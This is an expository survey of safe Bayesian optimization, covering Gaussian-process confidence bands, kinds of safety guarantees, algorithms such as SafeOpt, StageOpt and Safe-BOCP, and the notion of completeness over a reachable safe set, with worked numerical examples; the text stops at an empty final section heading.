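# Safe and complete exploration: what Bayesian methods can guarantee and what they must assume

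## The problem and the tools it is solved with

Safe exploration is learning by trying decisions when some of them must never be tried. The learner wants to find the best decision and can judge each one only by trying it, but some would wreck a machine or hurt a patient, and the learner does not know in advance which ones. One well-developed approach builds on Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that look for the maximum of an unknown function with as few measurements as possible.

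Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, used safe Bayesian optimization to tune the position controller of a small commercial quadrotor. The controller has two gains. One sets how hard the vehicle corrects an error in position, and the other sets how strongly it damps its own velocity. The search covered values from −0.6 to 0.1 for each gain, deliberately including positive values, which are certain to crash the vehicle. It began at (−0.4, −0.4), a pair that flies stably but badly; lower gains make the controller unstable. In each experiment the quadrotor had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and no setting was to perform significantly worse than the first. After 30 flights the algorithm had found a controller with a fast, smooth response, without trying any setting that fell below this performance threshold. An engineer with an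 accurate model of the vehicle could have computed the best gains without test flights, but the on-board controller was proprietary, and nobody had a model of it or of the time delays.

The same problem comes up in medicine. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers electrode arrays implanted along the spinal cord to help patients recover movement after an injury. Each decision is a choice of cathode and anode positions, and the objective is the activity that the stimulation triggers in the leg muscles. Bad configurations are often painful and set back rehabilitation. The data came from 351 stimulations of injured rats, in 126 distinct configurations. An overlapping team tested a later algorithm on human patients. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) reports that this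 algorithm explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy.

### The formal problem

Let D be the set of decisions, f the objective, and g₁, …, gₙ the safety functions, each with a threshold hᵢ. The learner wants to

maximize f(x) over x in D, subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ hᵢ for i = 1, …, n,

and knows neither f nor any gᵢ. In round t it picks a decision xₜ and receives f(xₜ) and each gᵢ(xₜ), all with measurement noise added. A safety function can be anything that an experiment reveals, such as the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle during a run. The 2015 formulation was narrower, in that f served as its own safety function and the requirement was simply f(xₜ) ≥ h. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two because a controller with high gains can track its target well on average and still overshoot and violate the limits on its inputs.

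The problem is unusual because the constraint applies to every xₜ, including those the learner tries only for information. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) uses this requirement to distinguish safe optimization from ordinary constrained optimization, which may try infeasible settings as long as the final answer is feasible. Even the first trial must therefore be safe, although no data exist yet to justify it. The learner is usually given a seed set S₀ of decisions known to be safe before learning starts. In robotics, a simulation or an engineer's experience can often supply this set, though its decisions usually perform poorly.

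A learner is safe if it never tries an infeasible decision, either for certain or with a stated probability over the whole run. It is complete if its search ends within a stated tolerance of the best decision it can reach safely from the seed set.

Both demands require drawing conclusions about untried decisions from a few noisy measurements of other decisions. The standard tool for this is the Gaussian process.

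### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. It is specified by a mean function, which most authors set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. With the usual kernels, this covariance falls as the points move apart, so similar decisions should have similar values.

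Suppose the learner has t measurements yₜ, with noise of variance σ². Conditioning on them gives another GP, whose mean and variance have closed formulas:

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the measured points, kₜ(x) is the vector of covariances between those points and x, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance depends on where the learner measured but not on the values it measured.

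As an example of the update, suppose decisions are numbers on a line, with threshold 0, seed set {0, 1}, kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and noise variance 0.1, and the learner wants to know whether x = 0.5 is feasible. Before any data, the GP gives it mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner tries x = 0 and measures 1.0. The covariance between 0 and 0.5 is 0.88, so the mean at 0.5 rises to 0.88/1.1 = 0.80, and the variance falls to 1 − 0.88²/1.1 = 0.29, a standard deviation of 0.54. Two standard deviations below the mean is −0.28, which is under the threshold, so x = 0.5 can't yet be certified as feasible. The learner then tries x = 1 and measures 0.6. Now the mean at 0.5 is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.30, which puts the lower end at 0.24, above the threshold. At x = 2, the mean is 0.16, the standard deviation is 0.78 and the lower end is −1.41, so the two measurements certify the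 points between the seeds but very little outside them.

### What the kernel assumes

That verdict on x = 0.5 rested as much on the kernel as on the measurements. The kernel in the example is the squared exponential, which describes functions so smooth that one can differentiate them any number of times. The Matérn family allows rougher functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the member with parameter ν = 3/2, which assumes only one derivative:

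k(x, x′) = κ² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r)

Here r is the distance between the points divided by a length scale, and κ² is the prior variance. If we use this kernel in the example, with κ and the length scale both 1 and the same two measurements, the mean at 0.5 changes only slightly, to 0.79, but the standard deviation grows to 0.47. The lower end therefore drops to −0.15, and the point is no longer certified.

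The length scale sets how far a measurement's influence extends. Halving it in the squared exponential kernel lowers the bottom of the error bar at 0.5 to −0.49. For the quadrotor, the team fixed the length scale at 0.05 for each gain before the first flight, based on an engineer's judgement that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 makes a large difference to performance. Many users of Bayesian optimization re-estimate such settings as data come in, but the error bars of a GP refitted this way may not contain the true function, and the method relies on them to keep the quadrotor in the air.

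Lipschitz continuity is a second way to express regularity, and it doesn't use probability. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every pair of points, where d is the distance between them. This means the function is nowhere steeper than L. If a decision's value exceeds the threshold by at least 0.4 and L is 2, every decision within a distance of 0.2 is also feasible. This rule is robust, but Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) point out in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that guarantees based only on a Lipschitz constant weaken rapidly as the number of dimensions grows, whereas a kernel can describe degrees of smoothness more finely.

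The third notion ties a single fixed function to a kernel. The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at various points, together with the limits of such sums. Each function in the space has a norm, which measures its complexity. For f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). With the squared exponential kernel of the example, the smallest norm of a function that takes the value 1 at one point and −1 at another a distance 1 away is 2.3. If the points are only 0.25 apart, it rises to 8.1. For a function that takes the value 1 at both of the original points, it is 1.1. An upper bound B on the norm rules out functions that are very large or that change very abruptly, where the kernel determines what counts as abrupt. If the kernel is continuously differentiable, such a bound also implies a Lipschitz constant.

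### Confidence bands and information gain

"Two standard deviations" was a convenience in the example. A safe method needs a confidence band, with lower and upper bounds that contain the true function at all points and at all times together:

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The scaling factor βₜ sets the width of the band, and δ is the failure probability that the user accepts. Srinivas and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by the square root of β, while others use β itself, as in this formula. A single normally distributed value falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. The band generally has to be wider than that because it has to hold at every point and in every round, including at points that the algorithm chose because of earlier noise.

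How much wider depends on how much the data can reveal. For measurements at a set of points A, the information gain is

I(y_A; f) = ½ log det(I + σ⁻² K_A),

the reduction in uncertainty about f. In the example the measurement at 0 is worth 1.20 (in natural logarithms) and the one at 1 adds 1.02. Repeating the measurement at 0 instead would add only 0.32, because most of what that point can tell is already in hand. The quantity γₜ is the largest gain that any t measurements could achieve. For many common kernels it grows more slowly than t, and proofs of completeness use this to bound the number of trials: if every measurement kept revealing as much as the first, uncertainty could persist indefinitely.

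Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the scaling factor that analyses of safe methods now use most, a 2017 result of Chowdhury and Gopalan:

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

R limits the size of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The theorem also places a condition on the noise variance entered into the GP formulas. So the band widens with the noise, the information available, the confidence demanded and the complexity that the user allows the function to have. Fiedler and colleagues also describe a version that replaces γ with the information in the data actually collected, which is easier to compute. In the running example, with B = 1, R² = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this version gives a factor of 4.7 instead of the rule of thumb's 2. The lower bound at x = 0.5 falls from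 0.24 to −0.56, so the proven band certifies much less than the rule of thumb does from the same two measurements.

### Why a Bayesian method carries a frequentist guarantee

The meaning of the probability in that band depends on whether the unknown function f is treated as random. In a fully Bayesian treatment, f is drawn from the GP, so a 99% guarantee averages over that draw as well as over the noise. Srinivas and colleagues prove one result of this kind. They also analyze what they call the agnostic case, in which f is any function whose RKHS norm is low enough. Most work on safe exploration uses this second approach.

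An engineer has one quadrotor, and a physician has one patient at a time. A guarantee that holds for 99% of functions drawn from a prior can still fail every time on that quadrotor, if its function is among the other 1%. The frequentist guarantee treats f as fixed but unknown, and randomness enters only through the data, for instance through sensor noise. If one repeated the whole experiment many times on the same system with fresh noise, the band would fail in at most a fraction δ of the runs. This holds for every function that satisfies the norm bound, even one chosen by an adversary, as Berkenkamp and colleagues remark.

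The GP then only computes a centre and a width, and we don't need to assume that the function was drawn from it. The guarantee instead depends on the kernel and the number B, and is only as reliable as they are.

### From GP-UCB to safe optimization

GP-UCB, an algorithm that Srinivas and colleagues presented in 2010, introduced confidence bands of this kind to the field. In each round it tries the decision with the highest upper bound, μ + βσ, which favours decisions with a high predicted value or high uncertainty. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the average shortfall from the best decision tends to zero, and gave the first convergence rates for optimization with GPs. But GP-UCB may sample any decision, and favouring uncertain ones is unsafe when some of them are dangerous.

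The 2015 paper by Sui and colleagues tests GP-UCB on film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, the fourth film GP-UCB recommended was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, also uses the lower confidence bounds and tries only decisions that they certify as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to handle several constraints separate from the objective. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, first enlarges the safe region and then optimizes within it. In a clinical trial, the first stage could consist entirely of questions about comfort.

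Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers or robots directly on hardware. Sixteen of them used safe exploration, and 57 used the plain method with no extensions. The sixteen include work on quadrotors, legged robots, a racing car, a free-electron laser and precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry. None of the 17 medical papers in the review used safe exploration, although patient safety was one of the original motives for it. The review looked mainly at control and robotics venues, so it does not cover the spinal work. Hardware studies of every kind rarely tune ten or more parameters.

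Most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization also set β to a constant, typically 2 or 3, instead of using the formula. The quadrotor flights used 2. Stenger and colleagues observe that such choices often invalidate the theoretical guarantee, though they may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

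## What it means for exploration to be safe

Researchers use "safety" for several guarantees, including the one users lose when they fix β at 2, and these differ a good deal in what they allow. For a single safety function g with threshold h, a round is a violation if g(xₜ) < h. The table lists the usual guarantees, roughly from strictest to loosest, and shows what each permits over 100 rounds when the user sets its level at 1%.

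| Guarantee | Requirement | Permitted in 100 rounds at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | g(xₜ) ≥ h for every t, in every run | No violation |
| Joint high probability | P(g(xₜ) ≥ h for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | Violations in 1 run out of 100 |
| Per-round probability | P(g(xₜ) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − ν for each t | Violations in 63 runs out of 100, if rounds are independent |
| Violation rate | (number of violations)/T ≤ α | One violation in every run |
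| Expected cost | E[total cost] ≤ budget | Any number in a given run, if the average over runs is one |

Deterministic safety implies joint safety, and joint safety at level δ implies per-round safety at the same level, but the reverse implications do not hold. With an independent 1% risk in each round, the chance of at least one violation in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, the risk per round would have to be about 0.01%. If the rounds are dependent, a 1% risk per round can produce a risk for the whole run anywhere from 1%, when the same runs fail in every round, to 100%, when every run has exactly one violation.

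A limit on the violation rate does not fit neatly into this order. It holds in every run, which per-round safety does not ensure, but it can permit violations that are certain to happen. A limit on expected cost, common in reinforcement learning, is looser still because it restricts only the average over runs. A method that violates the constraint in all 100 rounds of one run in 100, and never in the other runs, averages one violation per run.

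The joint version, which Berkenkamp and colleagues adopt, is the usual standard in safe Bayesian optimization. Some recent work proves a weaker guarantee. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) prove "per-iteration safety" and use it to tune the controller of a Furuta pendulum, which balances upright on a rotating arm. They set the risk at 10% per round and ran 20 rounds. If the rounds were independent, that level would permit an 88% chance of at least one violation. The experiment had no violations, which the theorem does little to explain.

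*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) relaxes the per-round requirement much further by admitting decisions whose upper confidence bound clears the threshold. With β = 1, this includes decisions with only a 16% chance of being feasible under the GP. Its justification is that in many real tasks a fair proportion of decisions are safe even under random search.

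Dividing the permitted risk among rounds can turn a per-round bound into one for all rounds. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, bound the measurement noise by simulating many draws from a noise model and taking the largest. To cover every round at once, they allow round t a share 6κ/(π²t²) of the total risk κ that the draws are unrepresentative. These shares never add up to more than κ, however long the run is. The number of draws needed grows slowly. With one function, κ = 0.001 and a 10% chance that the noise exceeds its bound, round 1 needs 71 draws and round 100 needs 158. However, only κ is divided among the rounds, and the 10% chance still applies to each round separately.

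### The argument behind the proofs

Proofs of joint safety nearly all rest on the same short induction. The learner keeps a certified set Sₜ, which starts as the seed set S₀, and tries only decisions in it. In each round it adds every decision x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓₜ is the lower confidence bound on g, L is a Lipschitz constant and d is distance. Methods that do without a Lipschitz constant add x′ whenever ℓₜ(x′) ≥ h.

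Let E be the event that the lower bound is valid, meaning ℓₜ(x) ≤ g(x) at every x and in every round, and suppose that E occurs. The seeds are feasible by assumption. Now suppose that everything in Sₜ₋₁ is feasible, and take any x′ in Sₜ. If x′ was already in Sₜ₋₁, it is feasible. If it is new, then

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

(Without the Lipschitz constant, the chain is g(x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x′) ≥ h.) So every point in Sₜ is feasible, and by induction the run contains no violation. Since E has probability at least 1 − δ, the run is safe with at least that probability.

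The guarantee is joint because E is a single event covering all rounds. A 1% risk stays at 1% whether the learner runs 10 rounds or 10,000, although in the 1% of runs where E fails, the band may be wrong in many rounds. If E is certain, the same argument gives deterministic safety. E is certain for a GP band without measurement noise when β equals a correct bound B on the RKHS norm. Methods based only on a known slope and bounded noise can also give deterministic safety.

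The proof uses a feasible seed set, a lower bound valid everywhere and at all times, and the rule that the learner tries only certified decisions. If the certificate includes a Lipschitz constant, that constant must also be correct. The proof does not use the upper bound or the objective, and it does not require uncertainty to shrink. It holds however the learner chooses among the certified decisions, even if it chooses at random. SafeOpt picks the most uncertain decision among those that might be optimal or might enlarge the set, while StageOpt, from Sui and colleagues, at first ignores the objective. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) selects the forces to apply to an aircraft fuselage during assembly, using a score that rewards promising objective values and closeness to the estimated safety boundary.

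A learner that never leaves the seed set is therefore safe. It needs no kernel, norm bound or confidence band, and it satisfies even the deterministic guarantee. In the quadrotor experiment, it would have flown the same sluggish controller 30 times. Methods with very wide bands come close to this behaviour, and Fiedler and colleagues note that the proven bands can be so conservative that they prevent exploration completely. So a safety theorem isn't enough to show that a method is useful, and we also need a guarantee about what the search finds.

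### Searches that accept violations

Constrained Bayesian optimization requires only the final answer to satisfy the constraints, so it may violate them during the search. A typical method scores each decision by multiplying its expected improvement by its probability of being feasible. A decision with an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of being feasible scores 3, so the method prefers it to a certainly feasible decision with an expected improvement of 2, even though it will probably violate the constraint. This is reasonable when a violation at most wastes an experiment. Stenger and colleagues give the example of minimizing a controller's energy use. The problem needs a limit on tracking error, because otherwise the best solution would be to set every gain to zero, but nothing breaks if a trial exceeds that limit. Engineers have used this approach on a computer-controlled machine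 tool and a four-legged robot.

Some methods fall between constrained and safe optimization by allowing up to a fixed number of failures. Other methods handle crash constraints, where a failed experiment reveals only that it failed. Fiedler and colleagues point out that if a robot can fall without damage, a few falls are worth accepting because bolder exploration can find a better controller.

Conservative bandits limit cumulative loss instead. In a 2016 formulation by Wu and colleagues, the learner's total reward must at every point be at least a fraction 1 − α of what a default option would have earned. If the default earns 1 per round and α is 0.1, a learner that has played the default for 45 rounds may then spend five rounds on an option that earns nothing, since 45 is 90% of 50. This constraint suits a business that can offset a bad week against good ones, but not a patient, because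 45 comfortable stimulations do not make up for five painful ones.

### A guaranteed violation rate without a correct model

All the joint guarantees above depend on a valid band, which depends on the kernel and the norm bound. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops both assumptions but allows a controlled rate of violations. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that set the width of a model's error bars from its past errors, without assuming the model is correct. The online version updates the width after each new result.

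Their algorithm, Safe-BOCP, keeps SafeOpt's way of choosing decisions but adjusts the scaling factor β as it goes. In its noiseless form, the learner sees whether each decision was feasible and sets eₜ = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. It keeps a running tally Δₜ of excess violations:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(eₜ − ρ)

Here η > 0 is a step size and ρ an internal target rate. The tally starts at some Δ₁ below 1 and determines the next scaling factor,

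βₜ = Φ⁻¹((c(Δₜ) + 1)/2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and c cuts its argument off at 0 and 1. A tally of zero or less gives β = 0, so the learner accepts any decision whose predicted value reaches the threshold. A tally of 0.95 gives the familiar 1.96. At 1 or more, β is infinite, and the learner may try only the seeds. Unlike the set in the induction above, the certified set can shrink, because the learner computes it afresh in every round.

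Suppose the user wants at most 30% violations in T = 50 rounds and sets η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0. The formula for the internal target is

ρ = (Tα − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η)/(T − 1),

which gives 0.276. Each feasible round then lowers the tally by 0.55, and each violation raises it by 1.45. If the first decision is infeasible, the tally jumps to 1.45 and the learner must return to a seed. That brings the tally down to 0.90, and the search resumes with β = 1.6.

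The theorem states that the violation rate over T rounds never exceeds α, whatever the constraint function is. The proof takes only a few lines. Once the tally reaches 1, the learner tries a seed, which is feasible, so the tally falls. It can therefore never exceed 1 + η(1 − ρ), its value after a violation that started from just below 1. Summing the update rule over all rounds gives

number of violations = (Δ_{T+1} − Δ₁)/η + ρT ≤ (1 − Δ₁)/η + 1 + ρ(T − 1) = αT,

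where the last step is the definition of ρ. The GP appears nowhere in this argument and affects only how well the search performs.

The argument holds only if ρ is at least zero, because otherwise the tally would not fall in feasible rounds. This requires αT ≥ 1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η, which is 1.5 with the settings above. With a 5% target and only ten rounds, a single violation breaks the limit, and the rule does not prevent one in the first round.

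When measurements of the constraint are noisy, the learner can't be sure which decisions were infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues count a violation whenever the measurement falls below the threshold plus a safety margin. They choose the margin so that the noise in one round exceeds it with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T), which is 0.42% for 25 rounds and δ = 0.1. For normally distributed noise, the margin is then about 2.6 standard deviations. The limit on the violation rate holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the noise is independent between rounds and the user knows a bound on its upper tail.

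The first experiments compare SafeOpt and Safe-BOCP on a one-dimensional problem, averaging over 1,000 runs. In some runs the GP has the correct kernel, and in others its length scale is three times too long, so it models the function as much smoother than it is. With the wrong kernel and a 30% limit on the violation rate over 50 rounds, SafeOpt exceeded the limit for much of the run, even though it used the function's true norm under the correct kernel. Safe-BOCP stayed within the limit throughout. It also reached 97.5% of the best feasible value by round 20, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by round 25.

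A comparison over 20 rounds with a 10% target is more favourable to SafeOpt. With the correct kernel and a large enough norm bound, SafeOpt made no violations and reached about 83% of the optimum. Allowing up to two violations, as Safe-BOCP did, raised this to 84.5%. When either the kernel or the norm bound was wrong, SafeOpt exceeded the 10% target but Safe-BOCP did not.

The noisy tests show the same pattern. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met its requirement only when the noise variance was at least 0.1, because more noise widens its band. Safe-BOCP met its own requirement at every noise level.

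Two applications used functions whose norms are unknown, so SafeOpt was run with a guess of B = 3. In the first, the algorithms recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as a violation. SafeOpt, which is designed to allow no violations, recommended some films rated below 4, while Safe-BOCP kept the share of such films within each target. The second was a simulated chemical reactor with adjustable temperature and acidity, where the yield could not exceed the selectivity (a measure of how much of the reaction goes to the desired product). SafeOpt again met its requirement only when the noise was large.

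The user gives up a lot under this rule. The target can't be zero, and a 10% target over 30 quadrotor flights allows three crashes. The count treats marginal and disastrous violations alike. The rule also doesn't spread violations out. In the 50-round example, 20 feasible rounds bring the tally down to −11, after which the learner can make eight violations in a row before β rises above zero. Finally, the method assumes that the learner can continue after each violation, which is realistic for film recommendations but much less so for a vehicle in flight.

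### Safety relative to a treatment nobody observed

In medicine, the natural threshold is often the outcome a patient would have had under standard care, and a new treatment should do no worse. But a patient who receives the new treatment does not also receive standard care, so nobody observes that outcome. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends Safe-BOCP to this case.

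They first collect data from patients under standard care. Part of the data trains a predictor of the outcome, and the rest shows how far the predictor tends to fall short. Adding a high quantile of these errors to a prediction gives an upper bound U that the unobserved outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. The safety function is then the new treatment's outcome minus U, plus a tolerance that the user chooses. To leave room for cases in which U is too low, the algorithm runs with a stricter target,

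α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

For α = 5% and ε = 1%, this target is about 4%. If the constraint contains four estimated quantities, each with its own ε of 1%, the target drops to about 1%. With the step size and starting tally used earlier, meeting the requirement on ρ then takes at least 144 rounds, compared with 38 for a single estimate.

The extension brings back an assumption that Safe-BOCP avoided, that the earlier patients are statistically interchangeable with the new ones, or become so after correct reweighting, for instance to account for an older population at the new hospital. And because ε is a probability, an unlucky run can exceed the target rate.

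Avery and colleagues tested the method on the film ratings and on a reactor simulator, which can compute the outcome the standard policy would have produced. Violations stayed below the target in both. Only a few of the violations the algorithm counted were real, because U is deliberately pessimistic. Ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded the target. When the tolerance was small, the algorithm often fell back on the standard policy and so learned little about alternatives. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

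## What it means for exploration to be complete

Completeness is the guarantee about what the search finds. It can't require the search to find the best safe decision, because there may be no safe sequence of trials that leads to it.

### The reachable set and its optimum

In their 2015 paper on SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues ask which decisions a learner could certify if it knew the function to within a tolerance ε at every decision it had already certified. In their setting f is both the objective and the safety function. From a set S of certified decisions, one step leads to

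R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x in D : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S }.

This one-step reachability operator is the Lipschitz rule from the safety induction, with f(x′) − ε in place of the lower confidence bound. The tolerance ε is needed because noisy measurements never determine f exactly, however often the learner repeats them. Applying the operator twice to the seed set gives the decisions reachable within two steps, and so on. The sets can only grow, so with finitely many decisions they eventually stop changing. The final set R̄_ε(S₀) is the reachable set, and the highest value of f in it is the reachable optimum f*_ε. A complete learner returns, after finitely many trials, a decision whose value is at least f*_ε − ε. SafeOpt provably does so, with the same probability 1 − δ that covers its safety.

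Suppose the decisions are the numbers 0 to 12 on a line, the threshold is 0, L is 1, the seed set is {1}, and f has these values:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The values of neighbouring decisions never differ by more than 1, so L is correct. A certified decision with value v then certifies everything within a distance of v − ε. With ε = 0, decision 1 has value 1.2 and certifies 0 and 2. Decision 2, at 1.5, adds 3. Decision 3, at 1.1, adds 4, and decision 4, at 1.7, adds 5. Decision 5, at 2.4, adds 6 and 7. The expansion ends there because 8 is one unit from 7 (value 0.6), two from 6 (1.5) and three from 5 (2.4), and each value is smaller than the distance. The reachable set is {0, …, 7} and the reachable optimum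 is 2.4. The best safe value, 3.0, is at decision 12, beyond the infeasible decision 8.

If f(8) were 0.3 instead of −0.3, all 13 decisions would be safe, but the search would still end at 7. The exact values at 0 to 7, together with L, aren't enough to distinguish these two functions. The learner has to be safe on both, so it can't try 8 on either. The benchmark is therefore the reachable optimum rather than the best safe value.

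The argument assumes that the Lipschitz constant L is the learner's only information about how values at different decisions are related, but a kernel can supply more. Sui and colleagues describe a version of SafeOpt that also certifies a decision when its own lower confidence bound clears the threshold. This version can go beyond the reachable set, and they state that a variant of their theorem still holds, with a worse limit on the number of trials. Dropping L entirely is riskier for completeness. In their work on noise models, Tokmak and colleagues note that an earlier method that avoided L lost the exploration guarantee.

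### Three optima

When f is both the objective and the safety function, the global optimum is feasible whenever any decision is, so in the example the global optimum and the best feasible value are both 3.0. They can differ when the objective is a separate function. Suppose the 13 numbers measure only safety, and the objective is 10 at decision 8, 9 at decision 11, 7 at decision 5 and lower everywhere else. The global optimum is then 10, but decision 8 is unsafe. The best feasible value is 9, at decision 11, which the learner cannot reach safely. Completeness requires the learner to find only the reachable optimum, which is 7.

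With several safety functions, a decision must pass the test for each one. In the operator that Sui and colleagues use for StageOpt, the tests for different functions can rely on different certified decisions. For example, one neighbour can show that a stimulation pattern is painless, and another that it stays within a limit on current.

### How the benchmark jumps

The tolerance changes the benchmark as well as the accuracy of the answer. Repeating the steps of the example with other values of ε gives:

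| Tolerance ε | Reachable set | Reachable optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | {0, …, 7} | 2.4 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.2 | {0, …, 3} | 1.5 |
| above 0.2 | {1} | 1.2 |

With ε = 0.05, decision 3 still covers a distance of 1.05, which is enough to certify decision 4, and every other step has a larger margin. With ε = 0.15, the seed still certifies its neighbours and decision 2 still certifies decision 3, but decision 3 covers only 0.95, so the expansion stops there. With ε = 0.25, the seed itself covers only 0.95, so it certifies no other decision. Raising the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.11 therefore lowers the benchmark by 0.9.

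The guarantee covers only these sets, but an actual run may get further. Suppose a learner has narrowed its confidence interval at decision 3 to a width of 0.15. The interval contains the true value of 1.1, so its lower end is between 0.95 and 1.1. Depending on the noise, the lower end may be at least 1, in which case the learner certifies decision 4 and can continue to decision 7.

The seed matters just as much. Starting from {10}, the learner reaches {9, …, 12} and the value 3.0, with any tolerance up to 0.6. Starting from {7}, it reaches nothing else even with ε = 0, because 0.6 is too small a margin to certify a neighbour. Decision 7 is reachable from decision 1, but not the other way round, so a seed near the edge of the safe region is a poor place to start. An overcautious L also shrinks the set. With L = 1.15, which is still a correct limit on the slope, decision 3 no longer certifies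 4 and the benchmark drops to 1.5 at ε = 0. (An L that is too small endangers safety instead.)

### Is a search complete if its benchmark is poor?

Under this definition, a learner with ε = 0.25 that tries decision 1 forever is complete, even though it could reach a value twice as high with a finer tolerance. This can also be a problem in practice. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which deals with mobile networks, warns that a badly chosen initial set combined with cautious exploration settings can keep the search inside its starting region, where it converges to the best point available.

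A completeness theorem therefore means little without its seed set, tolerance and Lipschitz constant. One remedy is to measure results against the reachable optimum for ε = 0, so that a coarse tolerance doesn't make the benchmark easier to meet. Sui and colleagues used this benchmark in 2015 on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid of decisions, starting from 100 random safe seeds for each function. GP-UCB, which ignores safety, had a negative average shortfall because it found better values outside the reachable set.

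The same experiment included Safe-UCB, which always tries the certified decision with the highest upper bound. It did worse than SafeOpt on average because it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum. This can happen in the example with 13 decisions. Suppose Safe-UCB has certified decisions 0 to 3, and its interval at decision 3 is [0.8, 1.4]. Decision 2 has a true value of 1.5, so its upper bound is at least 1.5, and Safe-UCB will not try decision 3. But it needs a lower bound of 1 at decision 3 to certify decision 4. Unless measurements elsewhere raise that bound to 1, Safe-UCB stays at a value of 1.5, although 2.4 is reachable. SafeOpt avoids this because it also tries decisions that look unpromising but might enlarge the certified set.

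### Finding the optimum and mapping the set

A learner can reach the optimum without knowing the whole reachable set, but StageOpt maps the set before optimizing, and its analysis has a separate theorem for each stage. The first theorem bounds the number of trials needed to certify the ε-reachable set. The second bounds the number of further trials needed to come within another tolerance, ζ, of the best objective value in that set.

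The clinical test of StageOpt consisted of 564 stimulation trials over ten weeks with one tetraplegic patient, who practised gripping. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had covered the total safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. This was a clinical judgement, because computing the reachable set requires the true function. Researchers can directly check whether a search was complete only in synthetic tests and on complete data sets.

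*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) objects that mapping the safe region is only a proxy for the real goal. In its plots, StageOpt spends many trials near the safety boundary even though the maximum is already known to be safe. In the paper's own algorithm, GoOSE, an ordinary optimizer proposes decisions that could still be safe according to the upper confidence bounds. GoOSE tries a proposal if the lower bounds already certify it as safe. Otherwise, it takes safe measurements to help determine whether the proposal is safe, and discards it if knowing the constraint to within ε would not be enough to certify it. The worst-case guarantee stays the same.

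Suppose again that the 13 numbers measure only safety, and that the learner's bounds on a separate objective already show that decision 2 is better than every decision from 4 onwards. StageOpt would still explore as far as decision 7, but GoOSE would not need to.

Sometimes the goal is the map. In safe active learning, for example, engineers want an accurate model of an engine over its whole safe operating range. A map also remains useful if the objective changes later. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines another end point, an equilibrium between the feasible zone and the model of what is still uncertain. For optimization, though, a complete map is more than completeness requires, and it often takes more exploration.

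### Safe regions beyond the reach of certification

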